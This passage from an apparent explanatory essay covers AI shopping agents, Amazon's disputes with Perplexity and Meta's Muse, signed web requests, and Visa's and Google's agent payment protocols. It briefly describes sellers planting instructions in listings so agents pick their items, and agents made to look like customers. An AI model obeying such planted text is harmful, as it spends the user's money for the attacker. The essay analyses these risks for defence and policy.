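The ruling gives developers a reason to run agents inside the user's logged-in browser, and Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own servers and other companies' sites. Running agents in the browser can keep passwords away from the developer, but it also lets the agent do anything the user's session allows and leaves no record that an agent acted.

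### Refusal by contract

Contract law may give Amazon the protection that the CFAA did not. After hiQ won its appeal against LinkedIn, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ ended up owing $500,000 and was placed under a permanent injunction. But Amazon's conditions of use bind its customers most directly. In comments published with McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether a ruling that clears Perplexity leaves Perplexity's users exposed to claims.

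Amazon has also used its terms against Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. In September 2026, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment details in its secure storage without seeing them, which sounds like the credential brokers described earlier. Amazon evidently recognised at least some of Muse's visits without the agent's cooperation.

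### Signing a web request

Any program can copy Chrome's user-agent string, so the string doesn't prove which software sent a request. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, lets software sign chosen parts of a web request, and an IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a way for bots and agents to identify themselves with these signatures.

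The method resembles the key-bound tokens described earlier, except that the agent's operator publishes the public key k on its own website. For each request, the agent signs a short text m containing the address of the site it is visiting, an expiry time e and a number n that it never reuses. It sends the signature s and tells the site where to find k. At time t, the site accepts the agent's identity if

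Verify(k, m, s) = true, the address in m is the site's own, t < e, and n is new.

The last three tests keep a dishonest shop or a thief from reusing the signature. The signature shows that the request came from someone holding the operator's key, but not who the user is, what she asked for, or whether the operator is honest. As with decentralised identifiers, the site still needs a list of operators it trusts.

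A browser like Comet makes this harder. If every copy contained the same private key, somebody could extract it and sign requests in Perplexity's name. Instead, Perplexity's servers could sign each request and return the signature to the browser, or each copy could have its own key with a certificate from Perplexity. Separate keys would let different sites recognise the same copy, and so probably the same user.

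### One purchase with a mandate

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies signed requests to shopping. Visa accredits agents for merchants and keeps a directory of the approved agents and their public keys. The signed message shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and can include details that help the merchant recognise the customer.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced a month earlier, focuses on what the user has authorised, which it records in signed statements called mandates. A user who is present at the purchase signs the exact basket, while one who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit. A payment mandate then shows the card network and bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

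Suppose the employee needs a suitcase for her conference, and a shop accepts both protocols. She tells her agent to buy a cabin suitcase for at most €120 by Friday, and signs an intent mandate with those terms on her phone. The agent visits the shop with signed requests and picks a suitcase for €109. The shop signs a description of the basket, including the item, price and delivery address. It compares the basket with her mandate, checks the agent's signature and hers, and sends the payment for approval.

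| Subject | What the shop can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | An approved operator's key signed the request | Whether planted text influenced the choice |
| The employee | Her key signed the mandate | Whether she understood it, or someone else had her phone |
| The item | It costs less than €120 and the mandate is still valid | Whether it fits her airline's size limit |
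| Her current wishes | Nobody has cancelled the mandate, if the shop can check | Whether she bought a suitcase herself this morning |

A rival seller could exploit the first gap. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes a property owner on a booking site who plants instructions in a listing so that agents choose it over others. A suitcase seller could do the same, and every signature would still be valid. The mandate would limit the employee's loss to €120. Signing the exact basket would protect her better, as long as she read it, but she would have to be present for the purchase.

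Two shops that check the mandate separately could each accept an order for €109, which is the same problem that arises when agents share a budget. Somebody who sees both payments, such as her bank, has to refuse the second. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose reserving the amount before each payment and issuing a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. The problem they describe is real, though they work for ChainIT, which sells such a system.

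### What identification would gain and cost

The clearest benefit of identification is that it helps trace a mistake to whoever made it. If the wrong suitcase arrives, the records can show whether the employee set bad terms, the agent ignored them or the shop sent something else. She can use those records as evidence for a refund, but the protocols don't specify who has to pay when the agent made a poor choice within her terms.

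Identifying agents also gives a shop finer control. If criminals find a way to hijack one company's agent, the shop could block that agent and still serve the agent's users when they shop for themselves. It could also ask the user to confirm an agent's purchases above a certain price, so that she can correct a mistake before paying for it. Amazon can't reliably do either if an agent's requests look like the customer's own.

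But a signature that makes it easy to block a dangerous agent also makes it easy to block a competitor's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites decades of lawsuits in which companies used the CFAA against comparison-shopping tools. It also warns that a site with a veto over visitors' software could forbid password managers and screen readers for blind users. A small developer might not get into a payment company's directory even if its agent was safe.

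Some useful tools work only if the site doesn't recognise them. The Foundation's brief describes a ProPublica investigation that used a program posing as an ordinary customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. In another study, researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, and found that the hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. A company that could recognise such tests could show them different results.

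The risk of tracking depends on what the signature identifies. A key shared by all of an operator's users reveals little about any one of them. A key for each user, or the customer details that a payment protocol can carry, would raise the privacy problem that Flanagan described for permanent identifiers. Even with a shared key, a shop can tell that software is choosing and could adjust its prices or product descriptions.

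These drawbacks are smallest for a purchase. The shop already knows the customer from her account, so naming the agent reveals little more about her. A mistake at the checkout can also cost money, while reading a public page creates much less risk. Comparison tools and researchers most need to go unrecognised when they read public pages. A requirement to identify agents is therefore easier to justify at the checkout than across a whole site.

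Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but it also wants an unrestricted right to refuse them, and refusing agents that identify themselves gives developers a reason to make them look like the customer. An operator gains from identifying its agent only if sites refuse identified agents less often than they catch hidden ones.
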